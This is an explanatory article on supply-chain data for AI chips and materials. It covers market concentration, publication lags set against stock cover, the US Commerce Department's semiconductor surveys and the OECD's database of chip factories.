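# Supply-chain data for AI hardware: chips, critical materials and the problem of late figures

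## How AI hardware is made and what data describe it

Supply-chain data for AI hardware are figures on the production, stocks, prices, trade and whereabouts of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and of the materials and machines used to make them. Most of these chips are AI accelerators, processors such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs that perform many thousands of arithmetic operations at a time. A few companies in a few countries make them, and some production steps have only one supplier. Governments want to foresee shortages, know how much they depend on a particular foreign factory, and detect when chips end up somewhere they should not be. The figures that would help are often months old when they appear, cover too broad a category of goods, or belong to a company with no reason to share them.

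### From quartz to data centre

Accelerator production starts with quartz, which smelters turn into silicon metal. Other plants purify the metal and grow it into large crystals, which wafer makers slice into thin discs. Quartz is common, but smelting it takes cheap electricity. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiled market shares for each layer of AI's supply chain and puts China's share of the world's silicon metal at 87 per cent in 2025 and the five largest wafer makers' share of their market at 90 per cent. AI hardware also uses small amounts of other elements. Tungsten, of which China supplies 79 per cent, forms tiny electrical contacts inside chips. Gallium goes mainly into power and radio-frequency chips, not the accelerator's circuits. Refiners recover it as a by-product of alumina, the intermediate product in making aluminium, and China accounts for 99 per cent of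 primary production.

In the next stage, the front end, a fab (a factory that makes chips on wafers) lays down a film of material, prints a pattern on it with light, etches part of it away, and repeats this for layer after layer. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands builds. Most advanced accelerators come from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC's share of the market depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how many components go into AI chips, uses 90 per cent as TSMC's share of world capacity in processes of 5 nanometres and below, with bounds of 85 and 95 per cent (*Methodology*). The market research firm TrendForce puts TSMC's share of pure-play foundry revenue, across old and new processes, at 72.5 per cent in the second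 quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Akimitsu gives Taiwan as a whole 92 per cent of leading-edge logic (chips that compute rather than store). That figure may well be out of date, because it comes from a 2021 report and, as *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) points out, some new fabs in the United States have since begun production with public money.

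High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor. It consists of stacks of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, placed close enough to feed the processor data at the speed it needs. Three firms make it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix of South Korea took 50 per cent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 per cent and the American firm Micron 18 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) (the shares total 101 because of rounding). Samsung's share was 21 per cent a quarter earlier. Jie (2026), in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*, attributes the increase to larger shipments of Samsung's newest products.

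The back end of chipmaking (cutting, packaging and testing) is the simpler half of the work for most chips, but accelerators need advanced packaging. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), processor dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. TSMC does about 90 per cent of this packaging. Some of the inputs are scarce, including substrates and T-glass, a glass-fibre material that keeps substrates from warping. According to TrendForce in I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*, Nvidia anticipated the shortage and bought early, while other large buyers, including Google, secured parts late and ran short.

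The packaged accelerators then go to server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Foxconn, which build them into racks with thousands of cheaper parts. Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, find this stage the hardest to trace because it involves so many components and assembly takes place in Asia, the United States and countries near the data centres, such as Mexico. The last stage of the chain is the data centres. Roughly half of world capacity is in the United States by most estimates, though the cloud companies do not publish a precise breakdown by country.

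Akimitsu puts many of these steps on one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the market shares *s*:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ *s*²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Cloud computing scores 1,410, HBM 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100, gallium 9,804 and EUV lithography 10,000. The HBM score dates quickly. It exactly matches the result from Counterpoint's market share figures for the last quarter of 2025 (57, 22 and 21 per cent), but the figures for the second quarter of 2026 give about 3,900.

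Industry-wide totals make chipmaking look less concentrated than it is for a buyer of accelerators. *The chip landscape*, the first study from a database of chip factories at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), finds that China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States hold nearly 90 per cent of the world's capacity to process wafers of every kind. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an OECD estimate that five economies account for about three-quarters of the value added in semiconductors. It also cites the OECD's warning that such totals can conceal much higher concentration in products that have no substitute.

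The step that limits production also changes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by HBM. Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027. Leading-edge logic was easier to obtain in those years because the four largest American designers of AI chips used only about 11 per cent of it and could outbid makers of phone and PC chips for more. Good statistics on packaging alone, built in early 2025, would have missed the main constraint by the end of that year.

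### The kinds of data and who holds them

| Kind of data | What it describes | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The most a plant can process | Chip makers; commercial sellers such as SEMI and TechInsights |
| Output | What plants actually produced | Producers; geological surveys, for minerals |
| Stocks | Materials, parts and finished chips in hand | Producers and users; company balance sheets, as a sum of money |
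| Orders and lead times | What buyers have asked for and how long they must wait | Buyers and suppliers; the trade press, at second hand |
| Prices | What buyers paid | The parties to each contract; price-reporting firms |
| Trade | Value and weight of goods that cross a border | Customs offices |
| Ownership | Who controls a mine, a fab or a batch of chips | Firms; company registries |
| Final location | Where the chip runs | Data-centre operators; sometimes the seller |

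Capacity figures alone don't show how many AI accelerators a fab produces. Capacity is usually measured in wafer starts per month, the largest number of wafers a fab can process in a month. This measure doesn't account for which chips are on the wafer, how big they are or how many of them work. The OECD converts all wafer counts to eight-inch equivalents, so 1,000 of the twelve-inch wafers that advanced fabs use count as 2,250.

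Output often has to be calculated from other figures. TSMC, for example, reports its revenue from each process generation. In the last quarter of 2025 its 3-nanometre wafers brought in 8.01 billion dollars, which Epoch AI divides by an assumed price of 20,000 dollars a wafer to get about 400,000 wafers. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the number at 385,000, so the method is not far off. But the count depends on the assumed price, and Epoch AI's plausible range of 17,000 to 22,000 dollars gives anything from about 364,000 to 471,000 wafers.

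Inventories are even harder to measure. Nvidia's balance sheet for January 2026 showed $21.4 billion of inventory: $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of unfinished goods and $8.8 billion of finished goods. These figures are at manufacturing cost and cover all of the company's products, so anyone who wants to know how many accelerators Nvidia holds must guess their share of the inventory and the cost of making each one. The United States has at times asked chip makers and users directly for their inventory figures.

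Lead times are an early-warning indicator because they tend to lengthen before users feel a shortage. In July 2026, makers of packaging equipment needed at least seven to nine months to deliver, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026).

Prices are the more familiar warning, and for minerals they are less use than one might expect. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost *C*, and its price is *p*, then

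∂ ln *C* / ∂ ln *p* = θ

so a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises the cost of the product by θ per cent. Suppose gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of some chip (an invented number). Its price could double and the chip would cost 0.1 per cent more, which few buyers would notice. Yet without gallium the maker has no chip to sell. Akimitsu concludes that the danger lies in losing the input altogether, and to see that coming one needs quantities and stocks.

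Customs offices record trade under HS codes, which come from the World Customs Organization's Harmonized System. The first six digits of a code mean the same thing in every country that uses the system. Countries can add digits for finer detail, but these don't match across borders. The codes mostly describe what an object is, such as an integrated circuit or a computer, and seldom how its buyer will use it.

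A shipment between two countries should appear in the trade records of both. Analysts can therefore compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports of the same goods, a method known as mirror statistics. The partner's records can stand in when a country publishes late or not at all, and a lasting gap between the two records may be a sign that goods were diverted. The gap may also come from differences in how trade is recorded. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values usually leave out. Goods that leave in June may arrive in July, and the two countries may each list a different trading partner for cargo that passes through a trading hub.

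Trade records can stand in for figures that companies do not disclose. In October 2026 the investment bank Bernstein used South Korea's regional export statistics to estimate HBM revenue for the third quarter. Samsung packages its HBM in South Chungcheong, while SK hynix produces in North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi, so the bank could treat each area's exports as one company's sales. It estimated 8.7 billion dollars for Samsung and 7.6 billion for SK hynix. Kwon (2026) reported these estimates in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, two days before the first of the two companies was due to publish its results.

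### Reference period, lag and revision

Every figure has a reference period, the month, quarter or year that it describes. The publication lag is the time from the end of that period to the day the figure appears. TrendForce's share for TSMC describes the quarter that ended on 30 June 2026 and came out on 9 September, a lag of 71 days. Counterpoint's HBM shares for the same quarter came out after 66 days. The lag understates how old the events behind a figure can be, because the quarter itself lasts three months. A disruption that began on 1 April would have been in its 157th day when the HBM shares appeared.

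Early figures are also provisional. By early August, Counterpoint had put the Chinese memory maker CXMT's share of the second-quarter DRAM market at 7 per cent, as reported in *Samsung remains world's biggest DRAM maker with 39% market share* (Shaik, 2026). In its September table, Counterpoint raised this to 10 per cent and lowered the shares of Samsung, SK hynix and Micron by one percentage point each. The August figures were good enough for a memory buyer, but anyone using them to judge China's progress in memory would have started from a share almost a third too low. The US Geological Survey, whose annual summaries are the main source on many minerals, also corrects figures for earlier years in later editions.

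### Why the figures are late or missing

Production data for critical minerals can lag by a year or more, while most countries' oil production data are available monthly, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Energy Minerals Observatory* (2025). Small operations, under-reporting and differing national rules on what companies must report account for part of the lag. Data are worst for by-products, because mining companies commonly leave out of their accounts any mineral that makes up less than 1 per cent of a mine's production value. A metal that is important to chip makers can therefore be missing from the records of the mine that produced it. The delay also affects policy. The United States based its 2022 list of critical minerals on data from 2018 to 2021, according to *Building Larger and More Diverse Supply Chains for Energy Minerals*, from the Washington think tank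 CSIS.

Trade secrecy accounts for much of the rest. TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI interpolates linearly between analysts' estimates of 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026. For 2027 the trade press has only what Chen calls market chatter, which puts output at 200,000 wafers a month or more. According to the full headline of *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* (Chen, 2026), the whole supply chain for TSMC's next packaging technology is under a gag order, so the suppliers who could confirm or deny such numbers have apparently been told not to talk. At the other end of the chain, the big cloud companies do not report their AI revenue separately.

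Coarse codes are a separate problem because they can hide detail even when figures are available and prompt. Carpinelli and colleagues could not isolate AI in the US national accounts, which include it in broader categories such as IT equipment and software. Finer categories can change the results. EconPol's *Mutual Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* finds that Taiwan, China and South Korea have led exports of finished chips since the early 2010s, but that the leading exporter varies across 75 types of chip.

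Many of the minerals trade in markets too small to have a public benchmark price like the one for crude oil. The world produced only about 909 tonnes of gallium in 2025, for example. Buyers and sellers tend to deal directly, under confidential contracts. The head of the EIA told S&P Global in December 2025 that many mineral markets are "near or totally opaque to most people".

The data that do exist are often collected by businesses that sell them. The OECD gets its fab data mainly from SEMI, an industry association, and the research company TechInsights, on terms that prevent it from publishing anything about individual firms. A government can buy the same databases, but it cannot easily publish the numbers or check how the seller arrived at them.

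Governments that hold reserves of strategic metals may also conceal their size, since a rival who knows the size can work out how long a supply cut-off would have to last. Chinese chip companies have little incentive to publish their capacity during disputes over excess production, and the OECD thinks its estimate of Chinese capacity is probably too low.

### Data lag against stock cover

A late figure does harm only if somebody needed it sooner. The simplest test is whether it appears before users' stocks run out. This means comparing the lag with stock cover, the number of days a user can keep producing from its inventory if deliveries stop. The same test works for a survey of chip buyers, a customs series or an estimate of gas supplies.

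If deliveries of a material stop on day 1 of a 30-day month, and the statistical office publishes its monthly figure 35 days after the month ends, the figure appears on day 65. A user with enough stock for 60 days would have been idle since day 61.

If the stoppage comes later in the month, the figures may still give little warning. If deliveries stop on day 16, the user can produce until day 75, and the figure published on day 65 shows half a month's supply missing, with ten days to spare. If they stop on day 30, stocks last until day 89, but the first month's figure is short by only one day's deliveries, about 3 per cent, which anyone would take for noise. The second month's figure would show the stoppage clearly, but it comes out on day 95, six days after stocks run out.

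A warning is also worth little on the very day the stocks run out, because finding another supplier takes time. In the worst case a user needs stock cover of about

*P* + *L* + *R* days,

where *P* is the length of the reference period, *L* the publication lag and *R* the time it takes to respond. If a replacement shipment needs 30 days in the example above, the requirement rises from 65 days to 95. With Counterpoint's quarterly HBM shares, *P* and *L* alone come to 157 days. For a mineral with annual data and a lag of one year they come to two years. And if the only remedy is new packaging equipment, with *R* at seven to nine months, a faster statistic would do little beyond helping officials to share out what there is.

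Where one measures in the chain also affects how soon a disruption appears in the data. Epoch AI assumes that HBM enters the packaging line about eight weeks before the finished accelerator is sold. If HBM deliveries stopped on day 1, accelerator sales might not fall until around day 56. The third month would be the first full month of low sales, and with a 35-day lag, the figure for that month would come out on day 125. A monthly count of HBM deliveries with the same lag would have shown the stoppage on day 65.

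This test is strictest when data are used for crisis response. Officials who decide how large a stockpile to hold can work with annual figures on consumption and imports if the market has not changed much since. Subsidies for new fabs depend on capacity plans that run years ahead, so the greater worry is that companies will delay or cancel the plants. Export controls require data on who owns chips and where they end up, and an old record may describe chips that have since moved.

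The most demanding use of supply-chain data, verifying an international agreement to limit AI, so far exists only in proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that monitors begin with HBM production, logic die fabrication, and the subsequent packaging, testing and server assembly, along with key inputs such as EUV machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes tracking every new AI chip from the fab to a controlled facility. Both rely on the small number of plants involved, although the first acknowledges that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. Quarterly market shares would be of no use for this kind of verification, because inspectors would need counts of individual chips from inside the factories.

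## The United States surveys its chip makers and users

Companies hold most of the figures on chip stocks and lead times, so governments can survey them to get this data. The US Department of Commerce did so in September 2021, after a shortage had halted car plants, and again in 2024, to find out how many American products contained older chips from Chinese foundries. Responding was voluntary in 2021 but mandatory in 2024. AI accelerators were not the main concern of either survey. The chips in short supply in 2021 were mostly cheap ones from older production lines, though AI servers also need some of these, for example to manage their power supply.

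### The request of September 2021

In *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022), the U.S. Department of Commerce traced the chip shortage to several causes. Even before 2020, manufacturers had trouble finding substrates and the equipment to make older kinds of chips. The pandemic then raised demand for electronics, while fires, winter storms and Covid shutdowns closed factories. The department said in remarks that carmakers built nearly 8 million fewer vehicles in 2021 than expected.

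In February 2021 President Biden ordered a 100-day review of the semiconductor supply chain. The resulting report called on the Commerce Department to help information flow between chip makers and their customers. A federal agency normally needs clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act before it can put the same questions to many companies. On 9 September Matthew Borman, a senior official at the Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), asked the White House budget office for emergency clearance. Borman (2021) argued in *Emergency Approval request letter for OMB* that the chip shortage was doing too much damage to wait for a routine review. BIS published the questions on 24 September and gave companies until 8 November to reply.

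The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) has separate questions for chip producers and users. The bureau asked producers which products had the largest order backlogs, where they made and packaged each one, and who its three biggest customers were. It also asked for lead times for each phase of production, both in 2019 and at the time of the request, and how many days of finished, part-finished and incoming stock they held. It asked users for their stocks and lead times for the chips they found hardest to get, how many they would buy over the next six months if supply were unlimited, and how many they expected to receive. Another question was about "decommits", when a supplier tells a customer that promised chips will not arrive on time or in full.

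Answers from chip makers and buyers can be used to correct each other. During a shortage, buyers often place the same order with several suppliers, which makes demand look larger than it is. BIS gave "potential inconsistent demand signals" as one reason for the request.

Chip makers are especially reluctant to let competitors see their customer lists and spare capacity. BIS let companies mark such answers as confidential if they also filed a version for the public docket. More than 150 organisations replied, including nearly all the major chip producers, but some answers were incomplete. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters that the Department would go "company by company" to get the missing information (Shepardson, 2022, *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices*).

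### What the answers showed

The Department published its findings on 25 January 2022. The median user's stock of chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. At that level, a stoppage of two or three weeks at a chip plant abroad could close an American factory and send its workers home. Median demand was as much as 17 per cent higher than in 2019, without a matching rise in supply, and respondents did not expect the shortage to end within six months.

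The stock figure covers only the chips that users named as the hardest to acquire, and it rests on answers from 25 users, according to Knight in *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels*. Users picked those chips because they were scarce in 2021, so stocks of chips in general had probably fallen by less. The U.S. Department of Commerce's press release, *Commerce Semiconductor Data Confirms Urgent Need*, left out this limit and gave the figures as the stock held by chip users. Still, the hardest chips to find were the right ones to ask about, because a factory stops when it runs out of one essential chip, however many others it has.

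Respondents named a lack of fab capacity as the main bottleneck, but also mentioned materials and the back end of production. The scarcest products were microcontrollers, analog chips for tasks such as power management, and optoelectronic chips for sensors and switches. Most were made with processes between 40 and 250 nanometres, many generations behind those used for AI accelerators. This breakdown was the most useful part of the results because it showed officials which producers and users to bring together, which an industry-wide total would not have done.

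The Department dates the shortage to 2020 without naming a month, but it reports that fabs ran at over 90 per cent of capacity from the second quarter of that year. The findings came out almost 22 months after the shortage began if it started in April 2020, or nearly 13 months after if it started at the end of that year. The survey accounts for only four of those months, so most of the delay came before it began.

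### The argument over subsidies

The Department used the results to press Congress for 52 billion dollars to support domestic chip production. It reasoned that the country had to pay for more fab capacity because existing fabs were full and users named capacity as the main bottleneck. In *How to Interpret Chip Supply Chain Data*, George Leopold (2022), a journalist at *EE Times*, accepted the figures as hard evidence of disruption but wrote that they did not on their own confirm the need for the money. He regarded Raimondo's reading as the sort of cheerleading for industry that commerce secretaries often do.

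Leopold was right about the logic. A shortage of capacity shows that the world needed more fabs, but not that companies would fail to build them without public money, or that the fabs had to be in the United States. The Department's own summary contained evidence that companies would build without subsidies. It cited a forecast that the industry would invest close to 150 billion dollars in 2021, when it had never before spent more than 115 billion in a year. The forecast, like the figure for fab utilisation, came from the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members stood to gain from the subsidies. BIS had asked producers whether they planned to expand and what prevented them from doing so. Their answers would have been the most relevant evidence, but the summary gives no figures for them.

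Officials had a case for acting, because a car plant with five days of chips puts its workers and suppliers at risk, and its owner doesn't bear the whole cost of a shutdown. But the same reasoning also supports larger stocks, which would have helped sooner than new fabs. Intel had just announced two fabs in Ohio and did not then expect production until late 2025. Later in 2022, Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, with more than 50 billion dollars for chip manufacturing, research and training. It is hard to say how much the survey contributed to the vote.

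### Where the older chips come from

By 2024 officials were less worried about a general shortage than about dependence on China. BIS expected China to account for almost half of all new capacity for mature-node chips, which are made with older processes, over the next three to five years. In January 2024 BIS began a compulsory survey of companies that build these chips into their products and companies that sell them. The results cover 97 users and 22 suppliers. The users' products contained an estimated $111 billion worth of chips, more than a sixth of world sales in 2023.

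According to the *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), 44 per cent of chip users could not determine whether their products contained chips from Chinese-owned foundries. Another 38 per cent said that some did, and 17 per cent could rule it out. The press release *BIS Publishes Assessment on the Use of Mature-Node Chips* (2024) rounded the 44 per cent up to "about half". Under Secretary Alan Estevez called companies "shockingly unaware" of their sources.

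That judgement is a little harsh, because the Bureau of Industry and Security had told companies in its *Frequently Asked Questions* not to ask their suppliers for missing data, in order to limit the work. The 44 per cent therefore measures what companies already knew. Some might have found out more by asking, but many would still have struggled. Users who know which firm designed a chip often can't tell which foundry made it, because many chips carry no visible sign. Distributors add another step between maker and user, and some suppliers refuse to share details they consider proprietary. For defence products with known or expected Chinese chips, respondents could name the foundry in only 23 per cent of cases.

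BIS estimated that Chinese-owned foundries made 2.8 per cent of the chips in users' products, or 1.3 per cent by value. As with gallium, the low share by value is not very reassuring, because products that brought in 66 per cent of users' revenue contained, or probably contained, at least one of these chips. The average car in the survey had more than 1,700 chips, so even a 3 per cent share would mean about 50 chips from these foundries per car.

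Three large respondents accounted for 80 per cent of the estimated use of Chinese chips, so a mistake by one of them could shift the total. BIS was somewhat reassured that companies with poor records gave estimates similar to those of companies with good ones, but a company without records may have guessed.

The suppliers' answers were more solid. Suppliers said that no other foundry was available for 31 per cent of the chips made for them at Chinese foundries, and that they already used a second source for another 41 per cent. A government that wants to reduce its dependence on China needs to know which chips have no alternative foundry, and customs data do not record this.

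### Too slow for an alarm

BIS asked for current stocks in 2021, and the answers were between 78 and 123 days old when the Department published them. The median user had less than five days of stock, so even a monthly statistic would have come too late to warn that user of a stoppage. The Department's Early Alert System was better suited to this. The Department ran it with the State Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to watch for Covid shutdowns at important chip plants abroad. Watching individual plants can give warning within days, but a system built around the pandemic might miss a fire or an export ban.

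The age of the data mattered less for slower decisions. The shortage lasted long enough that January's list of scarce chips was still useful, and officials could read the survey answers before the public saw any results.

BIS published its report on the mature-node survey about 11 months after the survey began, and filling in the forms accounted for little of that time. BIS gave companies 30 days to complete the survey and estimated the work at 12 to 16 hours each, or roughly 1,400 to 1,900 hours for all 119 respondents. Part of the delay came from checking responses, since BIS commonly sends a first response back for changes and extends the deadline.

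A single survey also cannot show a trend. BIS partly solved this in 2021 by asking companies for their 2019 figures, but officials still could not see whether stocks were recovering by the spring of 2022. Once the first survey had identified the scarce chips, BIS could have sent a much shorter form every month, asking only for days of stock and lead times. Companies might have answered it more readily than a second full questionnaire.

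### The power to compel answers

The legal basis for compulsory surveys is section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code). It lets the president demand information, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. Congress clarified in 2003 that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Officials must first define the purpose of an inquiry and make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to 10,000 dollars, up to a year in prison, or both. The European Commission has no such standing power over chip companies.

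The fine is trivial for a large chip maker, but the threat of prison or a court order is serious. The law also bars officials from publishing companies' confidential answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. An official who leaks them faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer. BIS therefore releases only aggregates, which outsiders cannot check against the original answers.

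Section 705 does not prevent BIS from repeating a survey, but BIS describes its chip assessments as one-time collections. Since those assessments, the government has mostly asked about other subjects or used other methods. In 2025 it invited public comments for an investigation into whether chip imports threatened national security, and the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) was among those that responded. Commerce sent the president its report on 22 December (Trump, 2026). The January proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, imposed tariffs and required Commerce to report on the market for chips in US data centres by 1 July 2026 (EY, 2026). The subject of that report is much closer to AI hardware than that of either chip survey.

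BIS has also used the Defense Production Act to collect data on materials. A February notice in the Federal Register (2026) included a reminder that companies must keep records of the relevant transactions for at least three years. The new collection supports government action on copper, and responses are mandatory, according to PolicyRisk's *Commerce Bureau Seeks Feedback on Defense Supply Prioritization Reporting*. In August, BIS sought comments on plans to collect data on recoverable critical minerals, according to Learn Laws' *Commerce Department Seeks Public Comment on Critical Mineral Data Collection* (2026). In November, Newsroom America reported that BIS and the Department of War would survey about 500 manufacturers on industrial 3D printing.

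Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended them to 11 December in a stopgap law (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would extend them to 2031, but by mid-August the Senate had no matching bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Section 705 keeps the power to demand information in force for two years after the Act lapses, so the surveys might outlast the rest of the law.

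## The OECD's database of chip factories

The Commerce Department's surveys covered chips in American products. No government can make every fab in the world answer a survey, so data on global chip production has to come from other sources. In June 2023 the OECD convened the Semiconductor Informal Exchange Network, a group of senior officials from 38 economies, and began to map production using commercial databases. It published the first results in December 2025.

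According to the OECD, the officials wanted to know where fabs are, where companies plan to build more, and whether capacity for some kinds of chip is growing faster than demand. They also wanted to know which chips and fabs could be replaced in a crisis. A carmaker that can no longer get a chip can look for a different chip that does the same job almost as well, or for another fab that can make the original. The OECD calls these chip substitutability and fab substitutability. Switching chips usually means changing the product, while switching fabs depends on what equipment other fabs have.

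### A common classification

Governments could not simply pool their figures, because the companies that sell fab data describe the same factory differently. A common label for a fab is its feature size, a number in nanometres that roughly indicates how fine its patterns are. SEMI gives one feature size per fab, often the smallest it can produce, while TechInsights gives a range, with a rough share of capacity for each size. A fab that SEMI lists at 40 nanometres may appear in TechInsights at 40, 65, 90 and 130.

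The OECD also compared three lists of the processes that Samsung offers as a foundry. Samsung's website listed eleven, SEMI five and TechInsights eight, and only the 3- and 28-nanometre processes were on all three. SEMI did not list a 5-nanometre process. Two governments that bought data from different sellers could have disagreed about whether Samsung had a kind of capacity used to make AI accelerators.

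*Chips, Nodes and Wafers* (2024), the OECD paper that sets out the common classification, divides chips into logic, memory, analog and others. Logic chips process data, memory chips store it, and analog chips handle continuous signals such as sound or voltage. Each group has subclasses, such as GPUs within logic. An AI server contains chips from several groups, including logic in the accelerator, memory in the HBM beside it and analog chips in the power supply.

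The OECD's *Speaking the same chip language* (2024) calls for data on each fab's general information (location, owner, status, start year and business model), capability and capacity. Capability covers the types of chip a fab can make, its feature and wafer sizes, and its transistors, materials and process technologies. Officials can use this classification to "assess the potential for substitution", but only if somebody has the data to fill it in.

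### What the database counts

The database has 1,433 fabs, of which 1,326 are in production, 53 are under construction and 54 are planned. The total includes 145 research and pilot lines. A fab counts as in production from its first test wafers, which can be many months before it reaches full output. Construction of a planned fab may start next quarter or in five years.

The OECD's conversion to eight-inch equivalents rests on area, which grows with the square of a wafer's diameter. For a fab that can start *W* wafers a month, each *d* inches across,

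capacity in eight-inch equivalents = *W* × (*d*/8)²

For a twelve-inch wafer the factor is 1.5², or 2.25, so a fab with 50,000 twelve-inch wafer starts a month counts as 112,500. For a six-inch wafer the factor is 0.5625, so the same number of wafers would count as 28,125.

The conversion makes fabs comparable by area of silicon, but area does not determine how many chips come out. A common approximation for the number of whole dies (individual chips) on a wafer is

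*N* ≈ π*D*²/(4*A*) − π*D*/√(2*A*)

where *D* is the diameter of the wafer in millimetres and *A* the area of a die in square millimetres. The second term allows for incomplete dies at the edge. A twelve-inch (300-millimetre) wafer holds about 65 dies of 800 square millimetres, a plausible size for a large AI processor, or about 640 dies of 100 square millimetres, which would suit a phone.

If the fab in the example made only the large dies, it would produce about 1.9 million working dies a month at a yield of 60 per cent and 2.6 million at 80 per cent. With the small dies it could make 32 million before defects, and if it were a memory fab it would make no processors. Its listed capacity would be 112,500 in every case. The number of working dies also differs from the number of AI chips, because some accelerators use two large dies and all of them still need packaging and, in most cases, HBM.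 Estimates of finished AI chips therefore start from other data. An estimate based on the OECD's figures would be 2.25 times too high unless they were first converted back to twelve-inch wafers.

### Where the capacity lies

World capacity is concentrated by company as well as by country, since the ten largest chip makers have about half of it. The OECD also breaks capacity down into six types of chip. The table below gives the figures in millions of eight-inch equivalents a month, and its last column covers fabs that companies had announced or were building.

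| Type of chip | Largest capacity in production | Largest planned additions |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic (below 20 nm) | Taiwan 1.55, United States 0.84, China 0.39 | United States 0.62, Taiwan 0.47 |
| Mature logic (20 nm and above) | China 4.23, Taiwan 2.48, Japan 1.24 | China 0.81, Japan 0.18, Germany 0.09 |
| Commodity memory (DRAM and NAND) | South Korea 4.58, China 2.37, Japan 2.21 | South Korea 2.36, United States 1.71, China 0.38 |
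| Specialty memory | Taiwan 1.18, China 0.92, United States 0.67 | United States 0.07, Taiwan 0.06 |
| Analog | China 3.64, Taiwan 2.09, United States 1.90 | United States 0.64, China 0.57, Germany 0.27 |
| Power and discrete | China 6.28, Taiwan 2.42, Japan 1.60 | China 0.48, Germany 0.32, Japan 0.19 |

China's lead in total capacity comes mostly from older kinds of chip. This measure counts a wafer of simple power chips the same as an equally large 3-nanometre wafer, which Epoch AI prices at about 20,000 dollars.

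The figures for China in the table add up to 17.8 million, more than its total capacity of about 12 to 13 million, because many fabs can make several types of chip and the OECD counts their full capacity under each type. For example, a fab with 40,000 wafer starts that can make both analog chips and specialty memory adds 40,000 to each of those rows. Another 375 fabs have no chip type in the data and are missing from all the rows. They make up nearly a third of the fabs in production, excluding research and pilot lines.

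Double counting affects the two rows that matter most for AI much less than the others. Of the 48 fabs that can make advanced logic, 96 per cent make nothing else, and more than 88 per cent of the 79 commodity memory fabs make only commodity memory. Only about a quarter of the mature logic and analog fabs make a single type of chip.

The rows for advanced logic and commodity memory are too broad for a buyer of AI accelerators. The first covers chips made at 20 nanometres and below, but accelerators use 3- to 5-nanometre processes, which are several generations ahead of 20 nanometres. The United States has more than half as much advanced logic capacity as Taiwan, whereas TSMC alone has around 90 per cent of world capacity at 5 nanometres and below. The second row combines DRAM, which goes into HBM, with NAND, the flash memory used for storage, so a new NAND fab would raise the total without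 adding any HBM.

A fab's business model also affects who can use it. Foundries make chips for other companies, including those like Nvidia that design chips but have no fabs, while integrated device manufacturers (IDMs) use their fabs for their own products. Some IDMs, such as Intel and Samsung, now also take outside orders. Foundries have more than half of the capacity only in China and Taiwan. In the United States, IDMs would still have more than half after the planned expansion. These results cover the 50 largest companies, which have 82 per cent of world capacity.

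### How old and how complete the data are

The OECD combined three commercial datasets: SEMI's World Fab Watch from the third quarter of 2025, TechInsights' 300mm Watch from September 2024, and the Semico Fab Database, which TechInsights also sells, from summer 2023. When the results came out in December 2025, the newest dataset was about three months old and the oldest more than two years old. The OECD corrected and supplemented the data with company reports, interviews and press coverage. It describes the result as a snapshot of September 2025, but some details may be older.

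The industry has grown quickly since then. SEMI (2026) reports that sales of chipmaking equipment in the third quarter of 2026 were 45 per cent higher than a year earlier. EMSNow's *Strong AI and Advanced Node Demand to Propel Semiconductor Equipment Investments* reports that one edition of SEMI's outlook for twelve-inch fabs lists 404 facilities and lines, with 198 updates and nine new entries. SEMI expects 13 twelve-inch fabs or lines to start up in 2026 and 23 in 2027, according to 许's *美洲晶圆厂设备支出2029年翻倍至406亿美元，AI资本开支竞赛转入订单验证期*.

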